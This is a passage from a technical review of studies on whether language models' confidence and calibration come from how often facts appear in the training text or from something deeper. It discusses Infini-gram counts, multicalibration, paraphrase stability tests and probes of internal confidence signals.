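Making this comparison for a real model requires its training text, which is public for the OLMo family of models. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens behind OLMo 3 with Infini-gram, a tool that counts exact sequences of tokens. Infini-gram keeps a list of every position in the text, sorted by the tokens from that position onward. All the occurrences of "Canberra" are therefore next to one another in the list, and the program can count them by finding the first and the last. Building the index took seven days on 16 large computers.

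The researchers would measure the base model's semantic confidence and accuracy on each question by sampling answers. They would then count how often the training text mentions the subject, the model's most common answer, and the two together. Infini-gram can find joint mentions within a window of up to 1,000 tokens, as *Counting Clues* (2025) explains. The researchers should count the model's own answer even when it is wrong, because a predictor that used the correct answer's counts would have information that isn't available when the model answers.

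The next step is to fit a predictor that estimates the chance of a right answer from the three counts alone. Half the questions are enough to fit it, and the other half can be used to test whether adding the model's confidence lowers its Brier score. A simpler version groups questions with similar counts into narrow bands. Suppose one band has 400 questions and the model gets 240 of them right. If it gets 120 right among the 200 questions on which it is more confident and 120 among the rest, its confidence adds no information to the counts. If it gets 150 and 90 right, its confidence contains information that the counts don't.

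The meaning of this result depends on which counts the researchers hold fixed. If they fix only the subject's count, confidence could still follow how often the subject and answer appear together. Fixing the joint count as well rules out that explanation. This is a strict test, since joint mentions are one way text connects a country to its capital. If the result holds with both counts fixed, confidence must depend on something less direct. It could be a relationship carried by other words, like the seasonal words that still put the months in order after Karkada and colleagues deleted the months' own co-occurrences. It could also be a longer pattern of words that pair counts don't capture, so passing the test would be evidence against simple frequency but wouldn't show that the model uses a concept.

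*Counting Clues* reports that its counts-only predictor can match a language model at choosing between medical diagnoses. The predictor uses how often each diagnosis appears with the concepts in a case. If researchers compared a model's confidence only with a crude baseline, such as the length of a subject's Wikipedia article, they could easily credit the model with information that better counts would also provide.

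### Calibration in every group

A model can be calibrated over a whole question set because its overconfidence on some questions cancels out its underconfidence on others, as in the earlier case of trivia and mathematics. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a model is overconfident about citations for theorems and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

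Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within every group on a chosen list. According to *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024), Hébert-Johnson and co-authors developed it in 2018 for groups that may overlap. In its exact form, it requires that for every group g and every level of confidence v,

the average of (y − f) = 0 over the questions in g for which f = v

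where f is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In practice, researchers accept small errors. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) squares the error at each level of confidence, weights it by how common that level is, and adds up the results for each group.

If the groups are well-known and obscure subjects, the constant predictor fails. It is 30 percentage points too low for one group and 30 points too high for the other, so its error is 0.3², or 0.09, in each. The popularity predictor passes with an error of zero. Calibration within each popularity band, often called stratified calibration, therefore shows that confidence reflects at least the information in popularity, but not that it reflects anything more.

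To detect the popularity predictor, the list needs groups that divide questions of equal popularity. One such group contains the easier half of both the well-known and the obscure questions. The model gets 95% of these well-known questions and 35% of these obscure ones right, so confidences of 80% and 20% are each 15 points too low. Real questions might be grouped into birthplaces, capitals and film directors within each band of counts. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) warns that what this kind of guarantee means to a user depends largely on how the groups are defined.

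A full test needs both the equal-count comparison and multicalibration, because a model might be more confident on the questions it gets right within a band but still overconfident on nearly all the questions in that band. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found a related problem: standard recalibration can improve the Brier score without removing the errors within subgroups, such as those based on popularity.

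By the loss argument, a base model should be calibrated within each popularity band if it can easily recognise which names are obscure. But Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration on each question set as a whole, so their good results don't show whether calibration errors on rare and common subjects cancel out.

Such errors can be large. In a multiple-choice experiment in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether they chose options of low, medium or high popularity, but their accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular. On some questions, every named option was wrong and the right answer was "none of the above". The models chose that answer 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. Popularity can therefore lead a model to the wrong answer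 while its confidence hardly changes. This doesn't contradict the loss argument, because ordinary text contains few questions like these.

### Errors in the counts

A count of "United States" misses "U.S.A." and "America". Including every alias overcounts, since "us" is usually a pronoun. Mozafari and colleagues took lists of aliases from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used GPT-4.1 to remove the ambiguous ones. Counting the remaining aliases still misses mentions such as "she" or "the Australian capital". *LMEnt* (2025) provides a training text that links such expressions to the things they refer to, with about 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities. But it has only 3.6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of OLMo 3's training text.

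Even for a single name, a count of exact matches is only a minimum. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that a different quotation mark or line break produces a different sequence of tokens, which Infini-gram doesn't count. The public index for OLMo 2 also leaves out the text from a short final stage of pretraining. If a query fails, the program returns nothing, which a script that doesn't check for errors would record as zero.

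Counts of long phrases are especially unreliable. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) found no match in 1.3 trillion tokens for 44% of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. Many of the missing sequences were not obscure. A count of zero for a question's wording is therefore weak evidence that the model was not trained on the fact.

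Errors of this kind make the equal-count test overstate the role of concepts. Suppose that two people each have a count of 100, but the training text mentions one of them another 10,000 times under a nickname. The test treats them as equally common. If the model is more confident about the person with the nickname, and more often right, its confidence may only follow the uncounted mentions, but the test would suggest that it depends on more than frequency.

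In many studies, researchers can't count mentions because the developers keep the training text private, so they use Wikipedia page views instead. Mozafari and colleagues compared the two measures for 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products, keeping only the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned of each type. The average rank correlation was 0.755, though this selection probably raised it. Among the least mentioned entities, the average was only 0.10. Page views can therefore separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they are nearly useless for ranking the obscure ones by how often they are mentioned.

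Questions about famous people may also ask about simpler facts, so a model could do better on them even if frequency had no effect. *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by asking the same multiple-choice question about two things of the same kind, one with many links in a public database and one with few, for 283,455 pairs. With worked examples in the prompt, the Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters got 75.6% of the questions right for the well-connected entities and 61.0% for the others. The researchers measured uncertainty by perplexity (how unexpected a text is to the model), which was 21.9 for the well-connected entities and 23.8 for the others. Frequency therefore seems to matter even when the question stays the same. But an unusual name can raise perplexity by itself, so the difference may not come only from lower confidence in the answer.

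Questions with equal counts can also differ in difficulty. If the model is more confident about capitals than about birthplaces, and gets more of the capitals right, its confidence will help separate right from wrong answers even among questions with similar counts. That would show that confidence depends on the type of question as well as on frequency, but not that it depends on concept relationships.

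Frequency can sometimes help predict the correct answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that countries with larger areas tend to appear more often in training text, with a correlation of 0.62 between log area and log frequency. A model asked which of two countries has the larger area could often be right by picking the more common name. If it were also more confident when one name was far more common than the other, it could be fairly well calibrated without any information about area. Asking about pairs of countries whose names appear equally often would remove this shortcut.

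### What counts explain so far

Frequency affects accuracy. In 2023, Kandpal and co-authors found that models were less accurate on questions about things their training text seldom mentions, and Mallen and co-authors found a similar effect using Wikipedia page views. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked three post-trained models who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. The error rate was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. The study used citation counts as a proxy for training counts, partly because changing a title's capitalisation or punctuation could alter its Infini-gram count.

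Models also have access to information about frequency. Mozafari and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model which of two entities was more popular, and the ranking from its choices had a correlation of 0.795 with the entities' counts in the training data. The model was post-trained, and the study did not measure its confidence in factual answers. Still, a model that can rank entities this well could use the same information to set its confidence.

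Frequency can affect calibration as well as accuracy. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) trained simple n-gram models on facts about films. As more of the facts appeared only once in the training data, the models produced more false statements and became worse calibrated. Because these models relied only on counts, the result shows what purely frequency-driven errors look like.

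Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing confidence against counts from a model's own training text. They had RedPajama-INCITE models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters answer trivia and other factual questions. They then looked up the counts of sequences of one to five tokens from the questions, and of shorter sequences from the answers. For open factual questions, the question's counts separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens always did better. On a balanced set of right and wrong TriviaQA answers, a threshold on this log-probability classified 76% correctly, and the best classifier that also used counts reached 78%. Counts helped more on NQ-Open, raising accuracy from 64% to 73%, but the results varied widely between runs.

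This is fairly good evidence that confidence doesn't just follow how familiar the wording is. But the counts covered pieces of the question and pieces of the answer separately, so confidence could still follow how often the subject and the answer appear together.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six post-trained models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They then counted the articles that mentioned both the subject and the model's answer, using Wikipedia rather than the training text. Confidence, measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens, tended to rise with this count even when the answer was wrong. For wrong answers from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between confidence and the count was 0.27 for films and 0.46 for songs, after controlling for the separate popularity of the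 subject and the answer. For basketball players it was slightly negative, probably because so few articles mention both the player and the city.

The researchers also classified answers as right or wrong from confidence, from the joint count and from both. These are the average percentages they classified correctly:

| Information | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 81.9 | 80.7 | 68.7 |
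| Joint count | 87.6 | 87.3 | 62.0 |
| Both | 89.5 | 88.4 | 69.9 |

On films and songs, the joint count did better than the models' own confidence, and adding confidence to it helped by less than two points. On basketball, adding confidence helped by almost eight points. So for two of the three sets, most of the useful information in confidence was already in the joint count. This is the best support here for an explanation based on frequency.

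However, counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both a film and the model's answer is close to looking up the fact. A film's article normally names its director, so if no article mentions both, the answer is probably wrong. The models were also post-trained, which often harms calibration, so a base model's confidence might have added more information to the count.

The same study shows the difference between calibration and resolution in real data. A small network that adjusted the models' confidence, using no other information, reduced the calibration error from 0.356 to 0.052. Giving the network the joint count as well hardly changed the calibration error (0.050), but it lowered the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.123 and raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88, a benefit that calibration error alone would not have shown.

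### Confident errors about well-known people

Frequent association can also produce wrong answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". They say this association helps a model state correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, but can also lead it to state that he was born there. (Obama taught in Chicago and took his degrees elsewhere, but the example works equally well with teaching.) A model that has learned nothing about a "Brenda Johnston" might instead give Portland as her birthplace without any association between her name and the city.

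For the experiment, the researchers used Wikidata to write 12,293 queries about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They tested two base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and always took the most likely next token. LLaMA completed 3,506 of the queries correctly.

To sort the errors, the researchers kept the model from using information from the person's name by blocking attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token's position to another. If an answer depends on the name, this should change the model's probabilities for the next token. They measured the change by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They called a wrong answer an associated error if its change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated error otherwise. LLaMA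 made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. For LLaMA, the AUROC values were:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
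| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Unassociated errors were easy to detect, but associated errors looked much like correct answers. The model's probability was no better than chance at separating associated errors from correct answers. Mistral's probabilities gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.46 for associated errors and 0.89 for unassociated errors. Some similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from how the researchers chose the threshold, as they acknowledge for their attention results. But they did not use the answer's probability or the person's popularity to set the threshold.

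The researchers also sampled five answers to each of several hundred queries and measured how well the answers agreed. Of their measures, this is the closest to semantic confidence, but they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and five samples give only a rough estimate. For LLaMA, agreement separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.84, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.62, so a model can repeat a false association almost as consistently as a fact.

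Refusal training had the same difficulty. After the researchers trained LLaMA to decline queries that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new queries of that kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

The mix of errors changed with the person's popularity, which the researchers measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular people, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. LLaMA therefore gave more correct answers about popular people, but also made more associated errors, which are hard to detect.

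For both kinds of error, the model's probability had almost the same AUROC as popularity. We would expect this if LLaMA's confidence depended only on how well known a person was. But it could also happen if the model was confident whenever it had learned something about the person, since it has usually learned more about popular people. Cheang and colleagues calculated AUROC across all levels of popularity together, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Even among the most popular people, about a third of the answers were unassociated errors. If the model gave these errors lower probabilities than correct answers about equally popular people, its confidence would depend on more than popularity.

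Detecting errors is a different task from calibration, so the results don't show that LLaMA was badly calibrated. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. The tests also used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but calibration depends on how often each occurs in practice.

Suppose a model answers 100 queries about the most popular people, with 52 correct answers, 14 associated errors and 34 unassociated errors. If its confidence were 0.79 in every correct answer and associated error, and close to zero in every unassociated error, it couldn't separate the associated errors from the correct answers. It would still be well calibrated, because 52 of the 66 confident answers (79%) are correct. Its Brier score would be about 0.11, compared with 0.25 for a predictor that used only popularity and gave all 100 answers a confidence of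 0.52.

So a model's confidence could depend on much more than frequency, and be well calibrated, even if the model never detected a false association. To be well calibrated, though, its confidence would have to account for how often such associations lead to wrong answers. A model with a confidence of 0.99 in the same 66 answers would have the same AUROC but be overconfident by 0.20 on them. Cheang and colleagues did not measure whether LLaMA behaves more like this overconfident model or the calibrated one.

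## Testing whether confidence survives a change of wording

Comparing questions with equal counts can show whether confidence depends on anything besides frequency. But a model might still be confident because of the question's wording. To test this, researchers can word the same question in several ways. The right answer doesn't change, so confidence that depends on meaning should stay about the same. This stability is one of the three criteria for a concept representation.

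### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Suppose researchers write four versions of each question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" They draw 50 answers to each version at temperature 1, group them by meaning and calculate semantic confidence. Two invented questions give these results:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance |
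|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.0483 |

Anyone who looked only at the averages would think the model was equally sure of both answers. With 50 samples, each confidence near 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.065, so the values would differ a little even if wording had no effect. Subtracting this chance variation leaves the part due to wording:

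between-wording variance = variance of the confidences − average of c × (1 − c) / n

Here c is the confidence for one wording and n is the number of samples. For question B, chance explains only 0.0035 of the total variance of 0.0483. The remaining 0.0448 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.21, so the model's confidence clearly depends on the wording. For question A, chance would produce a variance of about 0.0042, which is more than the variance of the four values, so they give no evidence that wording matters.

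The subtraction gives question A an estimated variance of −0.0039. A true variance can't be negative, but researchers should keep negative estimates when they average over many questions, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high. Averaging over 1,000 questions can also reveal an effect of wording too small to detect in any one question.

The confidences compared across wordings must all refer to the same answer class. If a model names Canberra in 70% of its answers to one wording and Sydney in 70% of its answers to another, its highest confidence is 0.70 both times, even though its answer has changed. Researchers can avoid missing the change by finding the most common answer over all the wordings and tracking its share in each. They can also count changes directly with the mismatch rate defined in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the share of questions on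 which a model's answer to the original wording differs from its majority answer across paraphrases. Such changes are common. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), only a minority of models consistently chose the same multiple-choice option across six wordings of a question.

Calibration needs a separate check for each wording, but these checks can miss unstable confidence. Suppose that under one wording, a model has a confidence of 0.90 on half the questions and 0.50 on the rest, and it answers 90% of the first group and 50% of the second correctly. If a second wording leads to the same answers but a confidence of 0.70 on every question, the model is calibrated on both wordings, although its confidence on each question has changed by 0.20.

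### Keeping the meaning the same

Researchers usually have another language model write the paraphrases, and that model can add or remove information. As a precaution, Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, used a paraphrasing model from a different family than the answering model and instructed it to keep all names, numbers and units unchanged. A program rejected any paraphrase that was empty, identical to the original or less than 60% of the original's length. After three failed retries, it used the original question instead.

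None of these automatic checks compares meanings, and Navarro Carranza still found paraphrases that added or left out information. Two post-trained models' accuracy on grade-school science questions fell by 6 to 10 percentage points after the rewording, but faulty paraphrases may explain part of the drop. The experiment did not measure confidence. For a confidence test, people should read each version without seeing the original and confirm that the reference answer is still the only correct one.

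*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary paraphrases of 24 scenarios kept a model's answer probabilities within a preset margin in at least 93.8% of cases. Reordering the evidence changed the probabilities more, even though the information was the same.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of adding text rather than rewording the question. The study took 995 questions that a post-trained Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples and added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 33.8%, so perfect agreement between samples doesn't guarantee a stable answer. This doesn't show that confidence depends on phrasing, because the added claims are new evidence. In ordinary text, a claim that several speakers have just made is likely to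 come up again, so a good next-token predictor should take it into account.

With base models, the example questions in the prompt matter too. If the examples are plain and only the test question has an unusual style, the mismatch may affect the model's confidence. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing the examples in the same style as each version of the test question.

Rewording the instructions is easier than rewording the question, but it tests less. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, gave 11 models ten versions of an instruction, including "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", without changing the question. For each of ten confidence scores, they calculated 1 minus the average standard deviation across the instructions. On two of their four question sets, the results ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, so confidence hardly changed.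 But the calculation included only instructions that led to an equivalent answer, and it left out confidence based on repeated sampling.

Stable confidence also doesn't rule out frequency as the explanation. Nearly every paraphrase of the question about Australia contains the word "Australia", so a predictor that relied only on how often the training text mentions a country would give those versions the same confidence. Rewording can show that confidence doesn't depend on phrasing, but to check that it doesn't depend on how often a name appears, researchers need questions about countries that the training text mentions equally often.

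### Llama 2 before and after post-training

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. For each question, they drew 12 answers, either all from one wording or spread evenly over two, three, four or six wordings.

Instead of sorting the answers into classes, they turned each one into a vector, so that similar answers were close together. They then divided the variance of the vectors into a part between wordings and a part within each wording. Their sensitivity ratio is the part between wordings as a percentage of the total:

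| Wordings × answers to each | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 25.5 | 32.1 | 16.7 |
| 3 × 4 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 25.0 |
| 4 × 3 | 44.2 | 46.3 | 40.3 | 43.9 | 33.3 |
| 6 × 2 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 54.6 | 50.0 |

A model that ignored wording would score roughly the baseline, which is above zero because the average of six random answers still varies by chance, with one-sixth of the variance of a single answer. The chat model's ratio was higher than the base model's in every comparison. Cox and colleagues conclude that large base models such as this one "generalize well from token representations to question concepts", and that post-training may make a model more sensitive to wording.

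The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. The base model also exceeded the baseline every time, so by this measure it was sensitive to wording too. There may also be a problem in the formula, which adds a small constant ε to avoid dividing zero by zero:

ratio = (variance between wordings + ε) / (total variance + 2ε)

If all 12 answers to a question are the same, both variances are zero and the ratio is ε/2ε, or 50%, so a question with no variation counts as highly sensitive. Suppose a model gives 12 identical answers to each of 40% of the questions, and its ratio on the others equals the 16.7% baseline. Its average ratio would be 30%, or about 33% if it did this on half the questions. If the published figures are averages over questions, as the definition suggests, a chat model could score higher just because it repeats itself more often.

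A separate result doesn't have this problem. Cox and colleagues measured how well the total variance of the 12 answers separated right answers from wrong ones. If wording distorted the spread of a model's answers, using several wordings should reduce the distortion. Going from one wording to six barely raised the base model's AUROC, from 0.875 to 0.881 on TriviaQA and from 0.778 to 0.779 on Natural Questions. The chat model's AUROC rose more, from 0.792 to 0.836 and from 0.681 to 0.731, respectively. The base model had plenty of room to improve on Natural Questions, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain why it improved less.

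This is fairly good evidence that we can learn about as much about this base model's uncertainty from one ordinary wording as from several. Cox and colleagues use "calibration" for AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration in the sense used here. They also sampled the Llama models at temperature 0.6 instead of 1 and tested only one base model.

Other base models may behave differently. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared answer probabilities across paraphrases of sentences about causes. The KL divergence was below 0.15 for some models with only pretraining, but above 0.5 for the base model Qwen-7B. Post-training doesn't always reduce stability either. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), instruction-tuned models were more stable than their base versions in 77.8% of matched comparisons, although the study did not measure stability by rewording.

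### Detecting truth in altered statements

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the Llama 2 result. The study tested whether a model's signals still separate true statements from false ones after changes to the text. Its ten models came from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, and nine were post-trained.

The researchers added up to five typos to each statement or inserted stray punctuation. They also put the words in an unusual order ("Much to learn, you still have"), negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained a linear and a non-linear probe on the activations at the last token. A third method used the model's output probability for the option "correct" when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct or incorrect.

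For the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False set of simple factual statements. AUROC fell as the altered statements became more surprising to the model. For each method, the researchers fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes and −0.64 for the output method. The non-linear probe's slope was much steeper, at −1.76, on statements made from MMLU questions and answers.

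The researchers trained new probes on each altered version of the text, so the decline means that the information itself had become harder to read from the activations, not just that old probes failed on new text. The decline also appeared on MMLU questions that the model normally answered correctly.

The only base model, OLMo with 7 billion parameters, allows one comparison with a post-trained version. These are the slopes for the non-linear probe and the output method:

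| Statements | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Output, base | Output, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −1.45 | −1.37 | −0.07 | −0.54 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.45 | −0.38 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.47 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| MMLU | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.14 | −0.53 |

The signal in the activations declined about as fast in both versions, so post-training can't explain the whole effect. The base model's output seems much more robust, but it may have separated the statements poorly to begin with, leaving little room for a decline. For this reason, Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama model from their comparison of sizes.

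### Why both results can be true

The two studies changed the text by very different amounts. Cox and colleagues used natural paraphrases, such as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Haller and colleagues wanted text unlike the training data, and they acknowledge that stray punctuation does not realistically reflect how people write. So a model could treat ordinary paraphrases alike and still fail on badly garbled text.

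The size of a change to the text poorly predicts its effect, though. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested four post-trained models on open-ended survey questions, such as which news source a person mainly uses. In one run, varying the spacing and punctuation raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 0.02 nats, while varying the wording raised it by 1.01. These questions have no right answers, so the result doesn't measure calibration, but it shows that post-trained models can be sensitive to natural paraphrases.

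The studies also measured different things. Haller and colleagues found a decline in how well models separate true statements from false ones, which is a matter of resolution. A model can lose resolution while staying calibrated, so this decline doesn't show that calibration got worse.

Even a fall in calibration after odd rewording would be hard to interpret. The rewording might have broken a surface correlation that the model's confidence depended on. But the loss-based explanation, as Nakkiran and colleagues state it, predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text. A model with a rich internal state for Australia might not activate it when given "Asutrlaia". Its confidence could then become unreliable, even if that confidence depends entirely on meaning when the spelling is correct.

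### Comparing rewordings of equal perplexity

To separate these explanations, researchers need to control how unusual each wording is. They can write perhaps 20 versions of each question and calculate the perplexity of each one with the model they are testing:

perplexity = e^(total loss on the text / number of tokens)

They can then compare versions with nearly equal perplexity. If they can search the training text with an n-gram index, they should also match the counts of short sequences, because perplexity only roughly tracks them. Across the altered versions of the True-False set, Haller and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between average perplexity and the logarithm of the average count of six-token sequences. The versions should also be about the same length, because matching perplexity alone could give a misleading comparison. In the MMLU results, the signal declined much faster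 on US history than on sociology, even though the history questions had lower perplexity, but they were also about ten times as long.

However, matching wordings by familiarity can't detect a model whose confidence depends only on familiarity, because the model will give the matched wordings equal confidence and pass the test. Researchers therefore also need to compare ordinary sentences with different perplexities. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, a model's accuracy is 0.70 for both a common phrasing and a rarer but natural one, but its average confidence is 0.76 for the common phrasing and 0.64 for the rarer one. The model is overconfident on the first and underconfident on the second, so its confidence depends partly on familiarity.

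Such a model could still be well calibrated on an ordinary question set, where easier questions may also have more familiar wording. Assigning the phrasings at random breaks this connection, because hard and easy questions then get the common phrasing equally often. Random assignment can therefore reveal that confidence depends on wording when a normal calibration test would miss it.

The possible results have different explanations:

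| Wordings compared | Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with equal perplexity and counts | Confidence varies more than chance allows | Confidence depends on particular words or their order |
| Ordinary, with different perplexities | Confidence changes but accuracy does not | Confidence depends on familiar phrasing |
| Ordinary, in both comparisons | Confidence stays the same | Confidence depends on something the versions share, such as their meaning or the names in them |
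| Ordinary and very unusual | Calibration fails only on the unusual text | The text no longer resembles the training text |

A result in the first row would count against the proposal that concepts explain calibration, if people had checked the paraphrases. A result in the last row would be nearly neutral, since both a concept-based model and a model that relies on surface features could fail there. Stable confidence across ordinary wordings would support the proposal, especially if the questions also had equal counts for their subjects and answers. None of these studies ran this set of comparisons on the semantic confidence of base models.

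Translation needs its own test because perplexity is not comparable between languages. Suppose an English statement has 10 tokens and a total loss of 30 nats, for a perplexity of e³, or about 20. Its French translation has 15 tokens and a total loss of 36 nats, for a perplexity of e^2.4, or about 11. The French statement is less probable as a whole but has lower perplexity because its loss is spread over more tokens. This could partly explain why translation reduced AUROC in Haller and colleagues' experiment without measurably raising perplexity. The models may also have connected the languages only loosely.

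A fair test would use French examples in the prompt, accept French names as answers and measure accuracy in French. The model may be less confident in French because it gets fewer questions right, and it would still be calibrated if confidence and accuracy fell by the same amount. If both were the same in the two languages, English phrasing could not explain the match between confidence and accuracy. Many names are spelled alike in English and French, so a language with a different script, such as Russian, would be a harder test. Its names would consist of different tokens and have different counts in the training text.

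## Finding a confidence signal inside the model and changing it

Comparisons of counts and wordings use only a model's answers, but researchers can also look for a confidence signal inside the model. They first check whether the activations at the end of a question, before the model starts answering, predict how confident it will be. They then alter those activations and check whether its confidence changes as expected. This second step is necessary because activations contain information that the model doesn't use.

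### Asking a model whether it knows

In early work, Kadavath and colleagues had pretrained models answer a question, then prompted them to label the answer true or false. They called the probability of the "True" option P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding worked examples mainly improved its calibration, and did less to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them, plausibly because the samples show how well the model's answers agree.

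P(True) concerns one particular answer. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's prediction, from the question alone, of how often it will answer correctly. The researchers added a small output layer to produce this prediction and trained it along with the rest of the network. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the prediction with the lowest loss was 20/30, or 0.67.

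The target for P(IK) differs from semantic confidence. If 35 of a model's 50 answers about the capital of France are Rome and 10 are Paris, its semantic confidence is 0.70, but the target for P(IK) is 0.20.

On new trivia questions, the P(IK) of the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The same model, trained only on trivia, reached just 0.606 on a passage-completion task. P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Counts from the pretraining text were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the rise.

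The training changed the whole network, so these results show that a model can learn to predict its own success, not that a base model already contains the prediction. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict the success of each of their two models with different pretraining data, here called A and B, starting from either model. For B's success, the AUROC was 0.872 when they started from B and 0.846 when they started from A. For A's success, it was 0.863 from either. This is slight evidence that B already contained a little information about its own abilities that A lacked.

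### Training a probe on a frozen model

A probe leaves the network unchanged. To look for a confidence signal in a base model, researchers can show it some questions with answers, add a new question and stop just before the answer. They record the activations at the last token in each layer, which might be 4,096 numbers per layer. They also sample 50 answers and calculate semantic confidence in the usual way. The probe then predicts this confidence from the activations h:

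predicted confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w is a list of learned weights, w · h is its inner product with the activations, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, and the prediction rises as the activations move along it. A probe trained instead to predict whether the answer will be right is a less direct test of where the model's confidence comes from, because it might detect errors that the model makes with full confidence.

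With 4,096 numbers per question and only 1,000 training questions, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels, so a high score on the training questions doesn't show that it has found a confidence signal. Researchers therefore need to test the probe on new questions, then repeat the whole procedure with the confidences shuffled among the questions. If the shuffled version still scores above chance on new questions, the procedure contains a mistake.

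The probe may also have learned that capitals are easier than birthdays. To check this, researchers can hold out whole subjects, for example by training on geography and testing on films. A text-only baseline, which predicts the same confidence from the question's words, shows how much the probe gains from the model's activations. Another model's activations make a stricter baseline, since anything they predict about the first model's confidence probably comes from the question itself.

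For the question of concepts, the most important baseline is a predictor that uses only counts of how often the subject and the answer appear, separately and together. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, so that always predicting a 50% chance of success gives an average loss of 0.69 nats. The counts reduce this loss to 0.55, a probe on the model's activations reduces it to 0.52, and using both reduces it to 0.51. The activations therefore reduce the loss by 0.17 nats on their own, but by only 0.04 when added to the counts.

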